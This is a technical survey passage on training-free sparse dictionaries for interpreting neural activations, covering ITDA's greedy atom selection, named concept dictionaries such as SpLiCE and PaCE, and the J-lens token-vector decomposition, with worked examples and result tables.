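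The method is greedy in that it never removes an atom that has become unnecessary and never returns to an activation it has rejected. It adds every activation above the threshold, in order of arrival, although Leask and colleagues describe it as selecting the activations that the dictionary approximates worst. Finding the worst one would require coding the whole dataset again after each addition.

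A small stream shows the rule at work. Let τ = 0.5 and L0 = 1, and start with an empty dictionary.

| Activation | Largest inner product | Squared error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | no atoms yet | 4 | enters as (1, 0) |
| (1.9, 0.3) | 1.9, with (1, 0) | 0.09 | rejected |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | enters as (0, 1) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5, with either atom | 2.25 | enters as (0.71, 0.71) |

With L0 = 2, ITDA would not have added the last activation, (1.5, 1.5), because (1, 0) and (0, 1) together reconstruct it exactly. If the last activation had been (0.4, 0.4) instead, ITDA would have rejected it even at L0 = 1, because its squared error would be only 0.16. Yet the two activations point in the same direction, and a single atom leaves half the squared length of each unreconstructed.

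### Which activations get in

The condition for entry is easier to interpret as a product. If u is the share of an activation's squared length that its code leaves unexplained, the activation enters when

u × ‖x‖² > τ

L0 acts through u, since a code with more atoms leaves less unexplained. The threshold τ, L0 and the data therefore determine the dictionary's size, which the user doesn't set directly. Lowering τ or L0 generally makes the dictionary larger. A dictionary built for one L0 may not suit another. In the example, the two atoms that remain at L0 = 2 are enough for codes with that L0, but using them with L0 = 1 gives an error of 2.25 on (1.5, 1.5).

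The factor ‖x‖² makes it easier for long activations to enter the dictionary. At L0 = 1 and τ = 0.5, an activation of length 2 enters only if it is more than about 21 degrees away from every atom (counting an atom and its opposite as one direction). For an activation of length 10, the threshold is about 4 degrees. The dictionary therefore covers the directions of long activations more finely than those of short ones. An activation whose squared length is below τ can never enter.

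This matters most in models with massive activations. If an activation has a squared length of 10,000 and its code explains 99.99% of that, the remaining error is 1, which still exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Several such tokens could therefore each receive an atom for differences that are tiny relative to their length, while ordinary tokens would need much larger relative differences. How often this happens in real ITDA dictionaries is unknown, but comparing the lengths of the stored activations with those of the whole stream would be a simple check.

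An absolute threshold is also hard to reuse across different parts of a network. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) applied ITDA to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model that generates images from text in a series of timesteps. The lengths of its residual stream vectors grow about tenfold over those steps. If the unexplained share stayed the same, the squared error would grow about a hundredfold, and a threshold that suits the first step would admit nearly every activation to the dictionary at the last.

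Shabalin and colleagues worked mainly with single-step images, but they normalised the activations before building the dictionary and replaced the squared error with the fraction of variance unexplained. Whether this removes the preference for long activations depends on how that fraction is computed. If each activation's error is divided by its own squared distance from the mean, then (1.5, 1.5) and (0.4, 0.4) are treated the same when the mean is zero. If the divisor is an average over many activations, the threshold becomes comparable between layers, but long activations are still preferred within a layer.

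Unusual activations also have an advantage, through u. An SAE minimises an average loss, so a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens has almost no influence on its dictionary. ITDA adds an atom for such a pattern the first time it appears, provided the existing atoms reconstruct it badly. This could help someone looking for rare behaviour, but a garbled line of text can also add one or more atoms that no later activation needs. The rule can't distinguish these cases because ITDA applies it to each activation before processing any later ones.

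Using unmodified activations as atoms has another drawback. As published, ITDA reconstructs an activation as a sum of atoms, without the offset b_dec that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 2, with the shared vector and all the individual parts perpendicular to one another. Reconstructing one activation from a different stored activation then leaves a squared error of 7.85, whereas using the shared vector alone would leave 4. The error is larger with the stored atom because the atom also contains its own individual part, which the target activation lacks.

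Using more atoms reduces the error to about 4 + 4/k, because an equal mixture of k atoms keeps the shared vector and averages out the individual parts. But the code then uses most of its L0 to recover an average. Subtracting the mean beforehand, as Shabalin and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

### Order, batches and the choice of solver

ITDA's decisions depend on what is already in the dictionary, so the order of the data affects the result. If the example stream is run backwards at L0 = 1, (1.5, 1.5) enters first, followed by (0, 2), which has an error of 2. Next, (1.9, 0.3), which was rejected in the original order, has an error of 1.28 and enters. The last activation, (2, 0), is close enough to (1.9, 0.3) to be rejected. Both orders produce three atoms, but the reversed order keeps (1.9, 0.3) instead of (2, 0).

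Coding activations one at a time would be slow, so Leask and colleagues process them in batches, and they note that similar activations in the same batch can all enter the dictionary. If the four activations in the example arrive as one batch, each is compared against an empty dictionary, so all four enter. The atoms from (2, 0) and (1.9, 0.3) then have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Removing exact repeats leaves both in place, unless the filter also removes near-repeats. Larger batches therefore tend to produce larger dictionaries with more overlap, especially at the start, when there are few atoms to compare against.

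The codes that Leask and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 70B suggest that the order in which activations are processed can have a large effect. Atoms 3910, 3944, 3981, 3993 and 4006 all appear to come from a single passage about heart disease, in reading order. If atoms are numbered in the order they were added, almost a hundred consecutive atoms came from this passage of roughly a hundred tokens, or nearly one per token. Across the whole dataset, fewer than one in fifty activations became atoms (17,939 of about a million). A small share of the documents must therefore have supplied a large share of the atoms, probably because those documents were processed early.

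This is an inference from a handful of examples, and the numbering could have some other explanation. It fits with Leask and colleagues' suggestion that data order could be "very important" for language models of this type. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so reading a document from start to finish produces a run of related activations. One could shuffle activations across documents before building the dictionary. The result would still depend on order, but no single document could fill a whole stretch of the dictionary.

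The description of the algorithm does not specify which atoms to discard when cropping the dictionary. Keeping the first atoms would also make the dictionary depend on document order, because those atoms come from the earliest documents. Keeping the most frequently used atoms would require another pass over some data and would partly undo the preference for unusual activations.

The choice of solver can also change which activations enter the dictionary. The ITDA paper gives MP and OMP as candidates, while Shabalin and colleagues describe the method as using gradient pursuit. When the stream is run backwards again, this time at L0 = 2, OMP can rebuild any two-dimensional activation exactly after (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 2) have entered. It therefore rejects (1.9, 0.3) and everything after it. MP first uses the diagonal atom with a coefficient of 1.56, then corrects with −0.8 times (0, 1), leaving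 an error of 0.64. That exceeds the threshold, so (1.9, 0.3) enters. Gradient pursuit gives the same result as MP here.

In this example, the choice of solver changes the dictionary itself as well as the codes later computed with it. Anyone who wants to reproduce a published dictionary should check which solver the released code (pleask/itda) runs, and use the same solver, threshold and L0.

### Three changes that did not help

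Shabalin and colleagues tried three ways of improving the construction on FLUX.1, but none significantly improved the trade-off between dictionary size and reconstruction accuracy.

One change limited early growth by adding only a fixed number of candidate activations at a time. This should reduce the number of similar atoms added from the first batches. In the example, a limit of one atom per batch would admit only (1.5, 1.5), which has the largest error against an empty dictionary, and the others would later be tested against a dictionary that contains it. But ranking candidates by error also strengthens the bias toward long activations, unless normalisation has removed it.

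Another change was to add the remainder to the dictionary instead of the activation. In theory, this is the most attractive of the three changes. If the dictionary already has an atom for "French" and the next input is a French contract, the remainder is closer to pure "legal text" than the contract's activation. With OMP, the remainder is also perpendicular to the atoms in the code, so the new atom doesn't overlap with them.

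The drawback is that a stored remainder takes more atoms to use. If an activation is stored, one atom is enough to rebuild it. If its remainder is stored instead, rebuilding the activation takes that remainder plus the L0 atoms chosen before it, which is one more than the limit allows. In the worked stream, (1.5, 1.5) leaves a remainder of (0, 1.5) if the search picks (1, 0). Scaled to length one, that is (0, 1), which is already in the dictionary, so adding it achieves nothing. Exact repeats would be rare among real activations, which have many more dimensions, but the extra atom would still be needed. This may be why the change didn't help, though Shabalin and colleagues do not offer an explanation. Storing remainders would also give up one of the advantages of stored activations, since a remainder is not something the network produced on a particular input.

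The last change pruned the finished dictionary with k-means, which clusters vectors into a chosen number of groups around their averages. Near-duplicates end up in the same group, so one vector can replace them all. Pruning didn't help, which is a little surprising because batching easily lets near-duplicates in. Perhaps the dictionaries had few of them, or perhaps small differences between similar atoms improved the reconstructions.

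I would not assume these results hold for language models. FLUX.1 has an unusually uneven residual stream, with most of the variance in a few dozen directions, and the account of the trials is brief.

### Greedy or random selection

There appears to be no direct test of whether ITDA's rule chooses better atoms than a random draw from the same stream. Leask et al. and Shabalin et al. both compare ITDA with SAEs, but neither group reports results for a dictionary of randomly chosen activations with the same size, L0 and solver. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of ITDA's performance comes from the selection rule and how much would come from any large collection of activations.

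The closest evidence comes from Moschella and colleagues, who compared ways of choosing anchors. One was farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. Another took the words or images closest to the centres of k-means clusters, and a third used frequent words, leaving out the 400 most common. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if every item's nearest neighbour in the other space is the item itself, and 0.5 if the item itself always ranks second. Each cell has one figure for each direction of comparison between the two spaces.

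| Choice of anchors | Words (FastText and Word2Vec) | Images (two vision transformers) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.27, 0.30 |
| Farthest-point sampling | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.37, 0.39 |
| Closest to k-means centres | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.25, 0.27 |
| Frequent words (top 1,000) | 0.84, 0.97 | not tested |

Moschella and colleagues call the results comparable across strategies and recommend random sampling as the simplest. This is fair for words, but for images, farthest-point sampling leads on this measure by much more than the variation between random seeds, although it is slightly behind on average cosine similarity. Frequent words did worst in one direction, which is a weak reason not to start ITDA with the most frequent activations.

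Farthest-point sampling is the strategy most like ITDA, since both add what the existing selection covers badly, so the comparison gives some reason to expect that greedy selection can help. But it measures how well two spaces agree, using dense lists of similarities, and doesn't directly test reconstruction from sparse codes. Exemplar Partitioning, a method from 2026, also keeps activations that are far from those already kept, but it assigns each new activation to its nearest exemplar instead of rebuilding it as a sum of several.

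Random selection could even give lower average reconstruction error than ITDA's rule. A random sample contains common kinds of activation in proportion to how often they occur. If 98% of the stream is ordinary English prose, so is about 98% of the dictionary, and standard scores average over tokens in the same proportion. ITDA's rule limits the error on each activation, at least when that activation is processed, and may use many atoms for the other 2%. It could have higher average error and still be better for finding rare features.

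A fair test would have to hold the number of atoms fixed, because the benefit of a larger dictionary could easily be mistaken for that of a better selection rule. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors on image classification with a frozen network. Reporting errors separately for common and rare activations, and for long and short ones, would also help, because the threshold rule should produce differences between these groups. The experiment would take little compute by the standards of this field, since building the random dictionary only requires collecting activations.

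## Class means and named concept vectors as the dictionary

A stored activation mixes many features, and the simplest way to isolate one is to average activations that share it. Suppose again that each activation is the sum of 60 perpendicular features of equal strength. A single activation has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with any one of its features. If 30 activations share one feature and differ at random in the others, their mean, minus the average of all activations, has a similarity of about 0.58 with the shared feature. With 1,000 activations, the similarity reaches 0.97. This method requires someone to identify which activations belong together, but it gives every atom a name before decoding starts.

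### From labels to atoms

The most direct labelled atom is a class mean, the average of N activations from the same class:

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A class mean keeps what the members of the class have in common and averages out the rest, but the shared features may include some unrelated to the label. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found purple flowers in nearly half of the monarch butterfly pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If half of a class shares a second feature of equal strength, the mean keeps that feature at half strength, and its similarity with the pure class feature stays below 0.9 however many pictures are averaged.

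A difference of means needs activations with the concept and activations without it, which *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) writes as the sets Z⁺ and Z⁻:

v = mean(Z⁺) − mean(Z⁻)

The subtraction cancels whatever both sets contain equally. If Z⁻ is every other activation, v points in the same direction as the class mean minus the overall mean, so the two atoms are identical once scaled to length one. The difference gives a new atom only when researchers choose Z⁻ to match Z⁺ in everything except the concept. *AbsTopK* (2025) objects that the method needs a labelled dataset for each attribute and typically yields a single vector, but acknowledges that this vector may control its concept better than a learned one.

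The third kind of atom needs no labelled activations, but it needs a model that handles both text and images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar output vectors, known as embeddings. The atom for "coffee" is the text encoder's embedding of the word. It reflects how people use the word in captions, so it leaves out what captions rarely mention.

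A name on the list may not give a useful atom if the training captions never mention the concept. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) proves, for an idealised version of this training, that all concepts absent from the captions end up with the same text embedding. The proof treats each concept's embedding as a free vector. A real text encoder shares its weights across words, so it would probably give these concepts different embeddings, but the differences need not correspond to anything in the images.

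### Subtracting the shared mean

Class means point in similar directions when all activations share a large common part. Suppose three classes have the means (3, 1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1). Each has a squared length of 10, and each pair has an inner product of 9, so every cosine similarity is 0.9. At that coherence, the guarantee for OMP covers only codes that use one atom.

The grand mean is (3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from the first class mean leaves (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the other two follow the same pattern. The pairwise cosine similarity is now −0.5. The same calculation works for any number C of classes arranged this symmetrically. The centred means sum to zero, so if each has length s and each pair has similarity ρ, the squared length of the sum gives

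Cs² + C(C − 1)s²ρ = 0, and therefore ρ = −1/(C − 1)

With three classes, the coherence is 0.5 and the guarantee covers only one atom. With 100 classes, the coherence falls to about 0.01 and the guarantee covers 49. These figures are a best case because real classes are not symmetric. For example, "cat" and "dog" will still be close after centring.

Centring also makes the atoms linearly dependent. In the example, the negative of any one atom equals the sum of the other two. An activation pointing directly away from the first class can therefore have the code "minus class 1" or the code "class 2 plus class 3". A solver that forbids negative coefficients has to return the second code, which is longer.

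The activation needs centring as well, and with CLIP this means using a separate mean for each encoder. Bhalla and colleagues found that image embeddings have an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 with one another, and so do text embeddings, while the average between images and texts is close to zero. The two kinds of embedding occupy separate narrow cones, and positive amounts of text atoms cannot add up to an image. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the mean image embedding μ_img from each image embedding x, and the mean concept embedding μ_con from each text embedding t. They then rescale both to length one:

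z = (x − μ_img) / ‖x − μ_img‖

d = (t − μ_con) / ‖t − μ_con‖

All the average similarities are then zero. When Bhalla and colleagues skipped this step, classification accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions all got worse. They add μ_img to the reconstruction and rescale again to return to CLIP's original space.

### Dictionaries decoded with a lasso

By default, the two best-known systems with named atoms, both from 2024, solve a lasso-type problem, the same kind that FISTA solves, rather than using matching pursuit.

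SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, has 15,000 atoms. These are the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. Bhalla and colleagues first removed sexual and other unsafe content, along with terms whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.9 to another term's. They require nonnegative coefficients because, they argue, most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite. Allowing negative coefficients improved reconstruction slightly but added concepts that were not in the pictures. A typical code has 5 to 20 atoms.

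Bhalla and colleagues tested these codes by replacing each image embedding with its reconstruction and classifying the image by the class name with the closest CLIP text embedding. With 20 to 35 atoms per image, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397 (scenes), from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101 (objects), and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007. Yet the cosine similarity between reconstructions and originals was often no better than with 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embeddings that words cannot express because it is not about meaning. Concepts missing from their word list would also lower the cosine similarity.

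Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) later measured larger losses in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, which compares SpLiCE with GRACE, their own trained method. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 61.9% with the original embeddings, 42.9% with SpLiCE's reconstructions and 48.0% with GRACE's. When the task was to find the right caption in the Flickr30k dataset, the top result was correct 67.2% of the time with the originals and 36.4% with SpLiCE. A classifier identified the type of activity in a video better from SpLiCE's codes than from GRACE's (a mean average precision of 86.1 against 72.5), but it needed about 633 concepts with SpLiCE, compared with about 28 with GRACE.

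The names are useful even when the reconstruction is poor. Averaging SpLiCE codes over the "woman" class of CIFAR100, an image dataset, put "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts, and a manual check found such clothing in at least 70 of 600 pictures. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses the same procedure to compare text embeddings before and after tuning the prompt by gradient descent. It uses a fixed list of words rather than an SAE because an SAE's latents have to be named separately.

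Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE* (short for Parsimonious Concept Engineering), brought named atoms to language models, with the aim of changing what the models write. The method works as follows:

1. Take the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English.
2. Have GPT-4 write about 30 sentences describing each one.
3. Run the sentences through the model and extract one direction per word at each layer.
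4. Have GPT-4 sort the concepts into benign and undesirable ones for the task.
5. For each new activation, find a sparse code and subtract only the undesirable part.

The last step amounts to x_new = x − Σ aᵢdᵢ, summed over the undesirable atoms. The remainder stays in x_new because it may hold grammar and other things that the dictionary lacks.

Decomposing an activation before removing a concept matters when atoms overlap. Suppose "red" is (1, 0) and "apple" is (0.6, 0.8), so "red apple" is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Removing everything along "red" leaves (0, 0.8), which also removes part of "apple". If the code gives each atom a coefficient of 1, subtracting the "red" atom leaves all of "apple", (0.6, 0.8).

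Luo and colleagues find the code with an elastic net, a lasso with an added penalty on the squared coefficients. This penalty tends to spread the weight over similar atoms instead of picking one almost arbitrarily, which helps in a dictionary with many near-synonyms. They tested PaCE on prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Meta's LLaMA2 chat models. For prompts about physical harm, the 13-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 13.6% to 99.3%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 54.9% to 54.1%. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 22.6% to 80.8%, but its MMLU accuracy fell more, from 43.4% to 37.1%.

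Only part of this comes from sparse coding. On the smaller model, Luo and colleagues started with a small dictionary of emotions and added their design choices one at a time. Decomposing activations over a dictionary of 10,000 concepts raised the safety score from 50.2% to 57.6%. The largest gain, from 65.1% to 76.5%, came from removing the top 50 undesirable concepts. The rival methods in the main comparison removed only one direction, "harmful", because subtracting 50 directions without a decomposition would distort the activation too much.

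Luo and colleagues also tried OMP on the same dictionary:

| Solver | Time per decomposition (seconds) | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, 50 atoms | 0.045 | 63.1% |
| OMP, 100 atoms | 0.182 | 64.4% |
| OMP, 150 atoms | 0.381 | 66.9% |
| OMP, 200 atoms | 0.749 | 70.8% |
| Elastic net | 0.411 | 72.0% |

OMP is about nine times faster than the elastic net with 50 atoms, but with 200 it is slower and still slightly less safe. Safety rises with more atoms, likely in part because short codes leave some of the harmful content in the remainder, which PaCE adds back.

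### Dictionaries decoded with OMP

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, built a dictionary from class means and decoded it with OMP. They averaged CLIP's image embeddings for each class, then averaged related classes to get a vector for each broader group, up to groups such as "animal". Each atom is the difference between a vector and that of its parent group. The vector for "cat" is then a sum along a path:

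cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

If the class means were the atoms, the shortest code for a picture of a cat would be "cat", which explains nothing. Taking each class mean's difference from its parent mean also centres the class means. If the three class means in the earlier example have a single parent, the differences are exactly the centred means, and the grand mean becomes a fourth atom, perpendicular to them. In larger hierarchies, the atoms for the broadest groups still contain the shared part.

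Plain OMP ignores the hierarchy and may explain a picture of a cat with both "animal" and "vehicle". At each step, Nguyen and colleagues' variant considers only the children of the last chosen atom. It keeps several partial paths so it can recover from a wrong early choice. On ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100, it picked atoms on the correct path more often than plain OMP. When there were few labelled pictures per class, it also classified ImageNet pictures more accurately than plain OMP and the other interpretable methods.

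The variant's gain in picking the right atoms comes partly from how the test is scored, since an atom counts as correct if it lies on the path to the picture's label. The variant can only pick atoms along a single path, whereas plain OMP can pick them from different paths. The same restriction prevents the variant from describing a cat in a car, because "cat" and "car" lie on different paths.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) used named atoms to decompose CLIP's weights instead of its activations. Each attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens or image patches, has a matrix that determines what it writes to the residual stream. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into 64 main output directions, each with a strength. Gentile and colleagues map each direction into the space CLIP shares between images and text, centre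 it as SpLiCE does, and decompose it over 1.35 million concepts from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge.

Their solver is nonnegative OMP with a modified rule for picking atoms. Instead of the inner product with the remainder r alone, each candidate atom d gets the score

r · d + λ × (average similarity of d to the atoms already chosen)

The second term favours related concepts. With λ = 0.3 and five atoms, one direction in the last layer gets the code "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14). This code is easy to read, but it uses five atoms for roughly one idea. Ordinary OMP tends to avoid such near-repeats.

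In Gentile and colleagues' tests, plain nonnegative OMP reconstructed the directions well but often chose unrelated concepts, while taking the most similar concepts gave related ones but poor reconstructions. The modified rule fell between the two. They measured interpretability by having a language model rate how well the concepts fit together, which is close to what the second term optimises.

A better test is whether editing the weights has the expected effect. On Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds against the wrong backgrounds, Gentile and colleagues had a language model read the codes and switched off every direction it linked to backgrounds or locations. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while switching off the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Suppressing unsafe content worked less well. For unsafe image queries, the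 share with the matching safe caption among the top ten results rose only from 38.9% to 40.4%, compared with 62.3% for a model trained for this.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free. The directions come from the weights alone, but the codes depend on a centring step that uses a mean image embedding computed from CC12M, a dataset of captioned images.

| Method | Atoms | Solver | Negative coefficients | What it decodes |
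|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE (Bhalla and colleagues) | 15,000 words and phrases | Lasso | No | CLIP image embeddings |
| PaCE (Luo and colleagues) | 40,000 concept directions per layer | Elastic net | Yes | LLaMA2 activations |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Class means minus parent means | OMP, plain or along a path | Yes | CLIP image embeddings |
| Gentile and colleagues | 1.35 million concepts | Modified nonnegative OMP | No | Directions in CLIP's weights |

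### Concepts missing from the list

If an activation contains a concept that is missing from the dictionary, and the nearest atom has cosine similarity c with that concept, fitting the atom gives it a false coefficient of c times the concept's strength and leaves 1 − c² of the concept's squared length in the remainder. At a similarity of 0.9, the wrong atom accounts for 81% of the squared length. At 0.3, 91% stays in the remainder, where later steps may assign some of it to other atoms.

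Editing can make the error worse. If "apple" is missing from the dictionary in the red apple example, a least-squares fit gives "red" a coefficient of 1.6. Removing "red" then leaves (0, 0.8), which is the same damage as editing without a decomposition.

Bhalla and colleagues found this problem on ImageNet, where many classes are animals, such as the "red-breasted merganser", that one- and two-word terms describe poorly. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably. The gaps therefore matter, but probably less than this gain suggests, because the test compares each reconstruction with the embeddings of those same class names, and the new atoms are almost copies of them.

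Gentile and colleagues compared lists of 3,498, 15,000, 153,000 and 1.35 million concepts. The largest gave the best reconstructions with every solver and code length they tried. They argue that smaller lists force the solver to use more generic concepts, and that SpLiCE loses distinctions such as that between "cherry red" and "scarlet red" because it removes similar terms. But a larger dictionary also gives the solver more vectors to fit with, regardless of which concepts they represent. SpLiCE's words often reconstructed embeddings no better than random vectors did, so the comparison needed a control with 1.35 million random vectors.

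Peirone and colleagues measured how well the similarity between two videos' codes matched people's ratings of how alike the videos were. With GRACE's full list of 2,139 concepts, the correlation was 0.563. Cutting the list to 343 concepts, chosen to cover the same space, lowered it to 0.514, and cutting it to 79 lowered it to 0.421. A list of 414 concepts that GPT-5.4 produced from a general request reached 0.523. A few hundred well-chosen concepts therefore preserve most of the correlation, at least for GRACE, which learns how to weight the concepts on its list. A lasso or OMP has to use the atoms as they are and might lose more.

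These experiments all change many atoms at once. Deleting the atom for one known concept would show how much of its coefficient moves to other atoms, which give the concept a false name, and how much is lost to the remainder.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) runs OMP on the text embedding of a target concept, using the embeddings of distractors as the dictionary. It keeps only the remainder, rescaled to length one, as a purified version of the target. When a distractor has a similarity of 0.9 with the target, the remainder's length is at most 0.44, so rescaling more than doubles any noise in it.

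Training can fill the gaps in a list of named concepts, but the method is then no longer training-free. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026) initializes 14,336-latent SAEs from a dictionary of named concepts and gives any remaining latents the usual initial values. These SAEs explained more of the variance than SAEs whose latents all started from the usual values. However, gradient descent can also change the named atoms, so their labels need to be checked again after training.

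## One vector per vocabulary token as the dictionary

A language model's vocabulary provides a ready-made list of names, so a dictionary with one atom per token needs no hand-picked list of concepts. It does need a vector for each token at the layer under study. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compute these vectors from the network's derivatives, a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They ran most of their tests on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth.

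### From derivatives to token vectors

The Jacobian here records how a small change to an activation affects the final layer's residual stream, at the same token and at all later ones. It differs for every prompt and every pair of tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs in 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each.

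To predict text, the model multiplies the final residual stream by its unembedding matrix, which has one row w_q for each vocabulary token q. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score that J predicts for token q is

w_q · (Jh) = (Jᵀw_q) · h

The vector Jᵀw_q is the J-lens vector for token q. If J has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and w_q is (0.6, 0.8), the J-lens vector is (0.6, 1.1). For the activation h = (1, 2), w_q · (Jh) and (Jᵀw_q) · h both equal 2.8.

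Averaging keeps the effects that are consistent across contexts. If a step in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every context, the average effect is 1. If a step in another direction raises it by 3 in half the contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the average is zero, although the individual effects are larger. The J-lens vector for "spider" therefore points along the first direction and has no component along the second.

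The method uses gradients only to measure the network, never to adjust an atom. Each prompt requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, and ten prompts were enough to beat two older methods in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. The first, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the activation, as if J were the identity. It works well in late layers and poorly in earlier ones. The second, the tuned lens, trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. It tends to show the answer too early and miss the intermediate steps.

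### A short list of words

The simplest way to read an activation is to rank all tokens by the inner product of their vectors with the activation, but the top tokens are often near-duplicates. For an SAE latent that responds to numeric limits, they include "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit".

A sparse code avoids much of this repetition. Suppose the vectors for "spider", "spiders" and "legs" are (1, 0, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (2, 1, 0). Their inner products with the activation are 2, 1.92 and 1, so the top two tokens are "spider" and "spiders". Gradient pursuit also picks "spider" first, but then subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 1, 0). This remainder has an inner product of 0 with "spiders" and 1 with "legs", so gradient pursuit picks "legs" next, and the code is 2 × "spider" plus 1 × "legs".

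Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit with nonnegative coefficients and usually at most 25 vectors. They call the resulting sum the activation's J-space component, and the J-space is the set of all such sums. Without a limit on the number of vectors, these sums could rebuild any activation exactly, because there are more tokens than dimensions and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, because it isn't closed under addition. For example, with a limit of one vector, 2 × "spider" and 1 × "legs" both belong to it, but their sum does not.

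### Occupancy and variance

A search over a large dictionary will always find vectors that fit an activation slightly by chance. For example, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions in 5,120 dimensions would explain roughly 7% of an activation's squared length. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the decomposition with an equally large set of random directions. They define occupancy as the number of J-lens vectors at which adding another improves the reconstruction less than adding another random direction would.

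Median occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers and then levels off at about 25. With that many vectors, the J-space component explains at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random directions explain. This is a very poor reconstruction, since more than 80% of the variance would remain unexplained even if chance added another 7%.

The random control may be too easy to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so any dictionary whose atoms lie mostly along those directions will do better than evenly spread vectors, whatever the atoms mean. In a related test on SAE latents, Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter control, random vectors with a matched covariance. The same control here might give an occupancy below 25.

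Occupancy also counts atoms rather than ideas, and several atoms in a J-space code may describe one topic. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list of animals, the top tokens already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked among the top 25 tokens anywhere in the middle layers, and one or two did so in a single layer.

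### The swap test

A component this small could be unimportant, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing it changes the model's answers. Their basic edit swaps the coefficients of two J-lens vectors and leaves everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is 2 × "spider" plus 1 × "ant" plus 3 units along the third axis, or (2.6, 0.8, 3). After the swap, the activation is 1 × "spider" plus 2 × "ant" plus the same 3 units, or (2.2, 1.6, 3).

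The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector in the model's activations, the output changed to 6, though neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

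These edits use J-lens vectors directly, so they don't show whether other directions could have the same effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the mean activation for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with 16 J-lens vectors to split each concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

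They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped in a different item using one part of the concept vectors at a time, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs. In a second experiment, they did the same for the unspoken step in two-step questions, using activations averaged over prompts that imply the same step, and counted how often the new answer was the model's top output.

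| Vectors used in the swap | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |

In the two-step experiment, the J-space component used 25 vectors and accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. When Gurnee and colleagues also fixed the relevant J-space coefficients at their original values, the 28% fell to 6%. Most of the effect of the other directions therefore seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

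A dictionary can evidently reconstruct an activation poorly and still isolate a part that the network depends on. The naming test is weaker evidence for this because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that raise a token's score, which is what the test measures. The two-step test is more convincing because the model never has to output the swapped concept. To check that the vector for "spider" doesn't simply contain some of the vector for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

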